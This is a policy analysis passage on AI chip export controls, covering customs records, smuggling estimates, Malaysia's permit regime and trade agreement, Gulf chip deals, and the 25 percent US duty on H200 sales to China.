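Every legal shipment of chips across a border produces a customs declaration, but AI hardware has no customs code of its own. Even a bare AI chip shares a code with the processors in cars and washing machines.

Officers also have little financial reason to look closely at duty-free goods. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn cited less frequent inspection to explain why trade jumps when a duty reaches zero. Less inspection also makes for poor records. If a $3 million rack is duty-free whether its importer declares it as a computer or a computer part, a misclassification loses the treasury no revenue, and nobody has much reason to correct it.

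Bringing back a duty might make customs officers more attentive, but it would also give importers a reason to hide the goods, as Brazil's reserved computer market did. Officers protecting revenue also focus on imports, while export controls depend just as much on checking what leaves the country.

Customs data are still useful in aggregate, and Epoch AI draws on them to estimate national shares of AI compute. AI racks are now so expensive that they account for much of the value recorded under their customs codes, even if they are a small fraction of the units.

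Researchers can also compare two countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror data. In September, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Mirror data rarely match exactly, even in honest trade. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, which adds a few percent. China also attributes imports to the country that made them, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. A server built in Malaysia and sold to China through a dealer in Singapore could appear as a Malaysian product in China's figures but as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Freight can't explain a sixfold difference, but indirect trade could explain more of it. The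 customs codes don't show whether the servers contained restricted chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate particular shipments, but it can't prove that any of them was illegal.

### Malaysia's permits and the missing list

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. It used a provision of its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers sensitive goods not on the regular control list. Badrul Hisham (2025), in *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age*, argues that this put Malaysia ahead of many of its neighbours and made it more credible as a place to make and run advanced hardware. The requirement came three months before the trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to align with American controls.

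The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. It doesn't require anyone to report who has the chips inside the country, so officials can check a declared export but can't easily notice when a rack of chips goes missing.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the country had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian customs has no complete record of Nvidia's data-centre customers. With the list, the government could track shipments in a public registry.

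The clearest evidence of how little customs records reveal is that a government had to ask another country for the names of importers on its own territory. Nvidia and the companies that build its servers know their direct customers, and BIS will learn of many more from licence applications and the reports on American recipients. But US law generally keeps licence information confidential unless Washington decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

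The list would be most useful for new shipments. Chips that arrived before the November rule did not need a US licence if they went to an ordinary Malaysian buyer, and some may have changed hands since. Malaysia would have to find these earlier chips through its own inspections.

### How many chips went astray

The published estimates use different methods, periods and units:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
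|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | Chips smuggled to China | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents smuggled to China | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–25 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade | $3.2 billion |
| C4ADS, September 2026 | July 2025 to January 2026 | Restricted chips in Chinese research institutions' purchasing records | At least 56, worth $1.7 million |

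CNAS (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty to BIS, whose enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even though its responsibilities had grown greatly since 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggled chips. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds an allowance for undetected smuggling to produce a 90 percent confidence range. The low end is about the same as the documented amount, so the rest of the range depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

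The documented chips alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China got legally or made for itself, which implies a total of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for smuggling gives the share of China's compute that arrived illegally:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

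The median is also larger than China's legal purchases from foreign chipmakers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk warns that this unit measures a chip's value for training and undervalues the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but run finished models well. Smuggled chips are therefore likely to matter more for training than for everyday use.

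The $3.2 billion Malaysian customs gap provides a rough check on Epoch AI's median. At $2.6 million per GB200 rack, that sum would buy about 1,230 racks, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer if spent on older servers. Even if the whole gap were smuggled AI hardware, it would account for only about a third of the median, so the rest would have to come from other countries or be missing from the trade figures.

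C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 chips in Chinese government records. They cost about $30,000 each and were part of much larger contracts. The count is a poor guide to the total, because private companies don't publish their purchases and most public buyers have no reason to list every component. But the records show that some restricted chips reached institutions with ties to the Chinese state.

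All these figures leave out rented chips. Chinese companies would need to rent only about 7 percent of the 9 million H100-equivalents on the market to match the median estimate of smuggled compute.

### Whether customs could do better

Countries could give AI hardware its own tariff code. The six-digit Harmonized System (HS) changes only about every five years, and the next edition takes effect in January 2028, but any country can add its own digits sooner. Brazil's tariff exemptions already describe data-centre accelerators by their connections and lack of video output. Such descriptions go out of date with each generation of chips, and a customs officer can't tell a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by looking at it. Requiring model and serial numbers on the declaration would work better, because manufacturers such as Nvidia could confirm them.

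Customs computers could also look for AI servers without a new customs code, since they already hold each shipment's price and weight. A $3 million rack weighing about 1.4 tonnes is worth roughly $2,100 a kilogram, several times as much as a typical office computer. Neither this check nor a new code would catch an importer who lies about the contents, but both would make honest records much more useful.

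More would come from matching records between countries, shipment by shipment rather than in yearly totals. Officials could then draw up a balance for each country:

unexplained = imported − installed − re-exported with a permit − scrapped

If Malaysia imported 1,000 racks, and its inspectors traced 850 to data centres, 60 to export permits and 10 to scrapping, 80 would be unaccounted for. This check requires inspectors who visit data centres and the supplier's export records, which are roughly what Malaysia has requested. It also requires trust, because the number of racks a cloud company owns is commercially sensitive.

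India's import authorisation system for computers is a less burdensome way to identify importers, because companies have to apply before they bring in servers. A country that wanted only this information could approve every application automatically.

Governments can also attach conditions to duty exemptions. Brazil could waive its duty on a rack only if the owner reported its serial number and location each year, and collect the duty if the rack disappeared. At 12 percent, the owner of a $3 million rack would have $360,000 at stake. But of the five countries that BIS singled out, only Brazil is outside the ITA. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already let servers in duty-free, so they would have to attach the conditions to something else, such as planning approval or tax relief. Malaysia could use its approval of data-centre projects. After Washington blacklisted the Singapore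 company Megaspeed and six affiliates in November over suspected diversion, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved projects not to do business with them.

Chipmakers can check a chip's location directly. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal between the chip and trusted servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that this is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

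Location checks are accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or in Beijing, which is what an export control officer most needs to know, but too rough to distinguish neighbouring data centres. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports behind Nvidia's tool work only on the company's two latest generations of chips, and a well-resourced opponent might fake a location. Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, so for rentals regulators still depend on the data centre's knowledge of its customers.

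### What it costs hosts and cloud companies

Cloud companies outside the United States face new limits from Nvidia as well as from Washington. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told them to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The article quotes a reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". The limit would most hurt companies that built their sites for Chinese customers, which they can't replace quickly.

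The country licences also put local companies at a disadvantage against American ones, because a local company may have to wait for a licence or be refused one. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each order a $3 million rack for sites in the same town, and the Malaysian company's licence takes three months. If the rack loses its value evenly over five years, the wait costs $150,000, the same as a 5 percent duty that only the Malaysian company pays. The cost could be lower if the company can delay paying for the rack, or much higher if it has a finished building sitting empty.

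Host governments complain that the rules are uncertain. On 18 November Malaysia was still asking American officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). Some of the 117 approved projects were already running and others were under construction. Their operators have to choose customers before they know which ones will require a licence.

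Host countries also need people who can assess chips. Badrul Hisham points out that measuring a chip's TPP and performance density takes specialised skills, and that compliance can be expensive for small firms. A company with five racks can't spread the cost of a trade lawyer the way a large cloud company with thousands of racks can.

Much of the cost will depend on how quickly Washington processes licences. BIS now has to handle applications for five more countries and for data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies above the limit, and CNAS already considered the agency short of resources in 2025. If a licence took seven months, the delay would cost the Malaysian company as much as a 12 percent duty, about what Brazil charges on computers.

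## Whether market access buys cooperation on export controls

Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the five countries that BIS placed under a licence requirement in November 2026, had already signed agreements on reciprocal trade with the United States. Malaysia had promised to align with American export controls. Thirteen months later, American officials named it as a country with a higher than normal risk of diversion. This seems to count against the leverage view, which holds that market access secures help with enforcement, but the agreement may never have been fairly tested.

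### What Malaysia signed

The tariff terms of October 2025 were modest. The United States would keep the 19 percent rate it had charged on most Malaysian goods since August, down from the 24 percent it first announced. Malaysia would cut its duties on American goods, phasing in some of the cuts over up to nine years, and help arrange about $70 billion of Malaysian investment in the United States over ten years.

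The 19 percent rate did not help chips or servers, which Washington had already exempted from the reciprocal tariffs. For those goods, Malaysia worried about a separate duty on semiconductors. According to MITI, the trade ministry, Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, including 56.2 billion of semiconductors. Cutting the duty on the rest by five percentage points would reduce tariffs by about 7 billion ringgit ($1.7 billion) a year. This is a rough figure, since some of the other goods got a zero rate and some, such as computers, were already exempt.

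The security terms are in Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of the text published by the American Presidency Project. Article 5.1 covers imports. When the United States restricts goods from a third country on security grounds, it intends to notify Malaysia, which must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. The aim must be to address a "shared" concern. If Washington put a quota on Chinese servers, Malaysia might have to restrict them too.

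Article 5.2 is about export controls, and its four paragraphs get weaker as they go on:

1. Malaysia "shall, through its domestic regulatory process," cooperate in existing multilateral control regimes, align with all unilateral American export controls in force, and ensure that its companies do not backfill or undermine them.
2. Malaysia shall cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on American blacklists, consistent with its own law.
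3. Malaysia shall explore setting up a mechanism to screen foreign investment for security risks.
4. The United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls.

The first paragraph makes a strong promise but gives little detail. It sets no deadline, whereas Malaysia must ban imports made with forced labour within two years of the agreement's entry into force. It also doesn't require Malaysia to inspect data centres, prosecute resellers or share records of chip shipments. Article 5.3 requires a separate agreement on customs cooperation, but that agreement is meant to catch companies that evade American duties. Malaysia could arguably comply with Article 5.2 by issuing a regulation without hiring anyone to enforce it.

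It is also unclear whether "in force" means the controls that existed when the two governments signed or those in place at any later time. On the second reading, Malaysia has promised to align with a rule that imposes licence requirements on Malaysia itself.

### Three readings

The two governments and their critics have described these clauses very differently:

| | Article 5.1, import restrictions | Article 5.2, export controls | The agreement as a whole |
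|---|---|---|---|
| USTR | Joint action against other countries' unfair trade policies | Cooperation | "Legally binding" |
| MITI | Malaysia acts only on shared concerns, after talks | Cooperation, subject to Malaysian law | Malaysia need not amend any law to sign |
| Yin | Malaysia must follow unless it can show that it does not share the concern | A binding duty to align | Less room for industrial and foreign policy |

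The American fact sheet lists these terms under economic security alignment, but on export controls it mentions only cooperation, as the Malaysian leaflet does. Neither government told its public about the promise to align with every unilateral control.

Yin's reading of Article 5.2 is better than MITI's. The phrase about the domestic regulatory process describes how Malaysia is to keep its promise and doesn't make the promise optional, though MITI is right that an American rule does not automatically become Malaysian law. The negotiators wrote a softer clause in the next paragraph of the agreement, so they could have written one here. MITI has a stronger case on Article 5.1, where Malaysia could argue over the word "shared". But the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes, so Malaysia would have to argue with the U.S. government, which sets the tariff.

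Yin objects mainly to what Malaysia loses. Acting against foreign companies at American request could expose it to retaliation from their home countries, or to claims by investors under its more than 70 investment treaties. The agreement also lets Washington bring back the old tariff if Malaysia signs a bilateral trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Yin thinks this clause wouldn't apply to the upgraded trade agreement between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), signed immediately afterwards, because that agreement is neither new nor bilateral.

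### Whether the agreement is in force

The signed agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify in writing that they have finished their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In February 2026 MITI told parliament that the governments had not yet exchanged these notices, according to Bernama's *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices* (2026).

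Sixteen days later the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. In March Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the deal his predecessor had brokered was not on hold but "null and void" (The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026)). His ministry retracted the statement, and his press secretary then confirmed it. The cabinet's spokesman said talks with Washington would continue (Malay Mail, 2026).

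The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) pointed out at the time that neither government had sent a written notice of termination. The agreement was still unratified in June. In July Johari said the government would carry out assessments and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Neither side appears to have announced an exchange of notices since then.

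Malaysia is best described as having signed the promise to align without yet being bound by it. Both governments still invoke the agreement when it helps their case. Johari declared it void in March, but when USTR proposed new tariffs on Malaysian goods in November, he objected that they would break the agreement's 19 percent limit.

That limit is also weaker than he suggests. The United States agreed to a rate only for its reciprocal tariff, which no longer exists. Article 7.4 lets each side add tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its security, so the November tariffs would be hard to challenge under the agreement even if it were in force.

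### What the court ruling did to the threat

Griffith University's blog post *Malaysia and the United States* describes the ruling as removing the legal instrument on which the whole agreement rested. The ruling also changed what Malaysia gained by complying. The reciprocal tariffs were replaced by a flat 10 percent tariff that applied whether or not a country had signed an agreement. When that expired in July, Malaysia moved to a 10 percent duty over forced labour, the lower of two tiers, according to The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026). Most Malaysian goods have therefore faced a general tariff about nine points below the rate the government signed for, without Malaysia having to ratify anything.

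Trade did not suffer either. Malaysia's trade with the United States rose by 39.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 378.7 billion ringgit, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026). In the first four months it had risen by only 10.1 percent, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). If trade in 2025 was spread evenly over the months, growth from May to September was more than 60 percent. These totals include imports and don't separate out chips, so they are weak evidence of why trade grew. But a minister looking at them would see no urgent need to ratify the pact.

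The tariff threat has returned, but the process is slower. USTR (2026) opened its investigations into excess manufacturing capacity on 11 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, and included partners that had signed agreements, such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan. It took more than eight months to propose rates. For Malaysia, it proposed up to 18 percent, or up to 25 percent if it is dissatisfied with the talks and with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement (Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026)).

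The two governments disagree about whether the 18 percent tariff would be added to the existing 10 percent. Johari told parliament that it would, for a total of 28 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). Newsroom America reports that USTR took existing duties into account when setting each rate, so the new rate isn't simply added to them. In that case the total would be 18 percent, one percentage point below the limit Malaysia says it was promised. Reuters, in The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), likewise describes the rates as capped at the levels in the trade deals.

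Washington's remaining tariff leverage over Malaysia is the difference between an 18 percent rate and a 25 percent rate. On the same 142 billion ringgit of exports, those seven percentage points come to about 10 billion ringgit ($2.4 billion) a year, more than the original discount was worth. Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to argue its case.

But the same seven points have to secure cooperation on everything in the agreement, including dairy imports, rare earths, digital taxes and forced labour. Malaysia could conceivably satisfy USTR by moving on several of these while doing very little about chips. USTR, which sets these tariffs, cares most about trade, while BIS, which worries about diversion, is in a different department. The tariff may therefore win cooperation in general but little on export controls.

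Malaysia has also gained less from signing early than one might expect. USTR would lower India's proposed rate to 17 percent and Singapore's to 10 if they concluded agreements, both below Malaysia's 18.

### What other partners promised

Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day as Malaysia. Yin finds that, under the clauses on import restrictions, Cambodia must implement matching measures without infringing its "sovereign interests", but has no more right than Malaysia to refuse. On unfair practices by foreign-owned companies, Cambodia has to act only when the United States asks, while Malaysia's duty would begin as soon as its agreement took effect.

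Other deals mention chips or export controls in quite different ways:

| Partner | Commitment | Form and status |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Cooperate on export controls, investment security and duty evasion | Framework in July 2025, agreement signed in February 2026 just before the court ruling |
| Taiwan | Companies to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, with limited relief from chip duties in return | Memorandum in January 2026, agreement signed in February |
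| European Union | Buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones | Joint statement of August 2025, a political commitment |
| India | Expand trade in AI chips and other data-centre goods, and cooperate on export controls | Joint statement of February 2026, with no final agreement by November |

Only the European statement explicitly ties chips to controls. The EU plans to adopt the security requirements first, and the United States will then "endeavor to facilitate" the exports. This order is sensible because the EU has to act before it gets the benefit. But most EU countries can already buy American AI chips without a licence, so the United States is offering them something they mostly have. The offer would have been a stronger incentive under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to several EU members.

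The United States used its trade deal with Taiwan to attract chip factories. Companies that build chip plants in the United States may import up to two and a half times their planned American capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. Taiwan was already tightening its export controls, and it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, months before it signed the deal. It was negotiating over tariffs at the time, so American pressure may have helped, but Taiwan also has strong reasons of its own to keep advanced chips from China.

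Indonesia's framework promises to cooperate, which is vaguer than Malaysia's promise to align, but BIS treated the two countries alike in November. The wording of these clauses seems not to have affected how American officials judged the risk of diversion.

### Chip access as the reward

The clearest trades of chip access for security commitments have been in the Gulf, where tariffs played little part. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia faced only the basic 10 percent reciprocal tariff, but they had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023.

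G42, the Emirati AI company, had used Chinese hardware for years. From late 2023 it began to remove that hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large as the campus. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, with security and reporting conditions.

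The United States had leverage over G42 because it controlled AI chips that the company badly wanted and could not get elsewhere in quantity. Washington could also release the chips in instalments and stop if something went wrong. A tariff discount for a whole country is a much less targeted reward, because it also goes to companies that don't handle AI chips, such as glove and furniture makers.

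The Gulf is an unusual case, though, because its governments are rich, have only a few state-backed buyers and have close military ties with the United States. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects with many different owners, and monitoring them all is harder than setting conditions for G42. In return for chips, the Gulf governments also agreed to invest in the United States, and that investment has nothing to do with diversion. People who hold the erosion view can fairly ask whether Washington would have refused the chips to a buyer with better security and less to invest.

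The American AI Exports Program, created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to make this kind of offer more widely. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre services, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The sellers must comply with export controls, but the order doesn't require the buyer's government to enforce them. Washington could still make enforcement a condition of the financing.

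The fourth paragraph of Article 5.2 describes Malaysia's reward only vaguely. The first big change in access since then has been the new licence requirement, so Malaysia has received nothing for its promise.

### What Malaysia did, and when

If tariff access bought cooperation, one would expect Malaysia to have done more about chips after it signed, and less after the court weakened the threat. The main steps look like this:

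| Date | American pressure | Malaysian action on chips |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips | The trade minister promises tighter rules |
| July 2025 | President Trump threatens a 25 percent tariff, and the press reports a draft rule limiting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia starts to require permits for exports and transit of American AI chips |
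| October 2025 | The United States agrees to keep the reciprocal tariff at 19 percent, the rate since August | Malaysia promises to align with American controls |
| February–March 2026 | The court strikes down the tariff | The minister declares the agreement void |
| November 2026 | BIS imposes the licence requirement and blacklists Megaspeed | Malaysia orders data-centre operators not to deal with Megaspeed and asks for a list of chip importers |

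Malaysia's first step came before the reciprocal tariffs, and its last came when it was paying none. Every practical step followed pressure aimed directly at chips. The July 2025 permits are the best evidence that tariffs influenced Malaysia, because it introduced them a week after the tariff threat, during negotiations. But reports of the draft chip rule had appeared only days before the tariff threat, so either threat could explain the permits.

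This evidence covers one country and a handful of events, and some of Malaysia's enforcement may never have become public. Its government also had its own reason to act, since a reputation for smuggling would scare off the companies that build its data centres. Still, the year after the signing seems to have had the fewest events of the period.

In July 2026, after the 10 percent duty began, Malaysia's human resources ministry knew what changes it needed to make on forced labour and had two years to make them, according to Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026). The tariff, the commitment and the deadline all concerned forced labour, whereas no American tariff has been tied to chip enforcement in this way.

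### Malaysia's answer to the licence rule

The five countries BIS singled out all have large data-centre industries or busy trade routes, and American officials judged that chips might leak from them. BIS did not choose them for having or lacking trade deals. Only Malaysia and Indonesia were among the eight countries that had signed agreements on reciprocal trade by February 2026. Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, Thailand had only a framework at the start of the year, and Brazil has had no such deal.

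Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim responded in parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies make in the country be exported only to the United States (*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said it would not agree to any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump so at the ASEAN summit in Manila.

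The condition he described differs from the BIS rule, which requires licences to send advanced chips *to* Malaysia and to data centres that serve Chinese companies. He may have been describing a separate demand from the trade talks, or describing the rule loosely. Either way, Malaysia gives up little by agreeing to it. American companies already have to follow American law wherever they operate, so Washington could impose such a condition on them without Anwar's agreement.

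Malaysian cooperation matters most for the companies Anwar declined to restrict, because American officials have less reach over them. If a Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia supplied China with chips that American companies may not sell there, it might well undermine American controls in the sense of Article 5.2. Malaysia could reply that the article covers only "its companies", and that a Chinese-owned plant isn't one of them. In practice, the foreign direct product rule would cover most of the advanced chips made in Malaysia. Anwar was also defending investment in factories rather than tolerating smuggled servers, and his trade minister asked Washington for the importer list on the same day.

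Tariffs had little to do with his reason for accepting the American condition. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he mentioned Nvidia and a $15 billion Google project. The Google project alone is worth more than six years of the difference between an 18 and a 25 percent tariff, as estimated above. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since only part of an investment is a gain to the host country, but they suggest why he was thinking about American companies.

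### Turning to Chinese suppliers

The erosion view predicts that partners under pressure will look for other suppliers, and Malaysia is a well-known example. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could break American rules. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026 as part of a national project. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day.

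One withdrawn announcement can't settle the dispute over leverage. Supporters can point out that American pressure seems to have worked, at least on what the government was willing to announce. Critics can reply that the interest existed and that private companies may have gone ahead more quietly.

For now, partners' choice of AI hardware depends more on supply than on loyalty. Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for its Chinese customers, so a Malaysian cloud company would struggle to replace American chips even if it wanted to. G42, which had the money to choose, moved from Chinese suppliers to American ones. There is little sign so far of any partner switching its main AI hardware to Chinese suppliers.

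Outside chips, Malaysia still works with both the United States and China. Johari announced his plan to defend the 19 percent limit at a ceremony for a local assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). A government that welcomes Chinese factories could also welcome Chinese servers once they are plentiful. The erosion view may therefore be right about what partners want, even if there is no effect on hardware for some years.

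### Why the deals did not prevent the licences

One explanation is that the deals produced too little cooperation. Malaysia promised alignment, told its own citizens that it had promised only cooperation, and then put off ratification. The threat of a 25 percent rate suggests that USTR also doubts how well Malaysia is keeping its commitments. But the tariff meant to secure the promise disappeared within four months, before either side had to do what it had agreed to, so it is hard to say that the exchange failed.

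A second possibility is that trade deals never moved chip policy. This fits the timing of Malaysia's actions, the vague drafting of Article 5.2 and the fact that BIS imposed licence requirements on countries with and without deals. It also fits the Gulf, where Washington got specific commitments in exchange for chips. But pressure from tariffs and export controls often came together, as in July 2025, so a tariff threat may have helped in ways that can't be seen from the dates. BIS also considers import restrictions useful here, since its November rule threatens them against countries that tolerate evasion.

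The third explanation is that Malaysia has become more willing to cooperate but lacks the means. It has a permit system for chips that leave the country but no complete record of the ones inside it, and few officials anywhere can assess the performance of an AI chip. This explains the request for the importer list well, but it doesn't excuse everything. Malaysia approved the 117 data-centre projects itself and sent all their operators instructions about Megaspeed within weeks, so it could also have asked them what hardware they had installed.

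The second explanation is the most important, and the third accounts for much of what Malaysia has not done. The first remains mostly untested. On this evidence, a government that wants help with chip enforcement would do better to offer faster licences in return for specific steps, such as a registry of AI servers and regular inspections, than to add a clause to a general tariff deal. It would also have to deliver the licences, which Washington has not yet done for Malaysia.

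Early 2027 will provide a partial test. USTR is due to settle Malaysia's tariff in the first quarter, and the last part of the licence rule takes effect in February. Because the two pressures coincide, the kind of concession Malaysia makes will reveal more than its timing about which one it is responding to. New laws on forced labour or easier entry for American farm goods would suggest the tariff, and a registry of AI servers would suggest the licences.

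## Licensed chips for China and the 25 percent US duty

The US government linked a tariff to export licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, whereas Malaysia's tariff and chip licences came from different departments and had little to do with each other. Since January 2026, a company with a licence to sell the chip to a Chinese customer has had to bring it to the United States first, where customs collects a 25 percent duty. This is the clearest case so far of a government charging for access to a controlled chip.

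### Why Washington used an import duty

The Trump administration first tried to take a share of the revenue. In July 2025 it began licensing sales of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in August it planned to take 15 percent of those sales in return. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said no regulation had put the plan into effect, according to Fortune (2025). By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its quarterly filing, so the government's 15 percent would have come to about $7.5 million.

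The plan also had legal problems. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court used this clause to strike down a harbour tax on exports, because it was a percentage of the cargo's value rather than a fee for a service. A 15 percent share of export revenue looks much like that tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the chip controls, also bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application.

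The Constitution allows taxes on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so customs can tax the chip as an import if it enters the United States on its way to China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he would let approved Chinese companies buy the H200 and that the United States would receive 25 percent. Five weeks later the White House imposed the duty by proclamation, justifying it by US dependence on foreign chips without mentioning China or exports. Cassidy Levy Kent noted at the time that using Section 232 to carry out the December promise would be novel.

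A court might still ask whether the duty is in effect an export tax, since it exempts most uses inside the United States and so falls mostly on chips about to be exported. But Nvidia, the company with the best grounds to sue, had little reason to challenge the arrangement that gave it access to Chinese customers.

### The route from Taiwan to China

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped to China directly from Taiwan still faces the presumption of denial.

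Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to Tencent for $30,000 each:

1. Nvidia applies for a licence. It certifies that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers, and it describes how Tencent will secure the chips and screen anyone who uses them remotely.
2. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States and pays the duty, which is at most $7,500 a chip.
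3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the application says.
4. Nvidia exports the chips, without the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods (known as drawback).
5. Tencent gets permission from the Chinese government to import them.

BIS also caps the total computing power of each chip model shipped to China at half of what has been sold to US customers for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell 500,000 to China. This cap should now rise slowly because American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips.

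The duty applies only within two narrow bands, while the licence rule covers everything below its ceiling. Nvidia's older H100, which owes no duty, therefore qualifies for the same case-by-case review as the H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless describes the duty and the licence rule as using the same performance thresholds.

Foreign-trade zones, the American form of free zone, may be another gap. The proclamation fixes the duty rate when chips enter a zone but charges the duty only when they leave it for the American market, so an exporter might try to ship from the zone directly to China. BIS makes this harder by requiring the laboratory to do its tests inside the customs territory. But the laboratory needs only a sample, so the rest of the batch could perhaps stay in the zone. The law firm Polsinelli nonetheless advised companies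 re-exporting these chips to China to plan for both the duty and the licence (*Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, National Law Review, 2026).

### Eleven months of sales

The new policy had almost no effect in its first six months. Even before BIS published the rule, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the quantity of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

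The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the quarter to 25 October.

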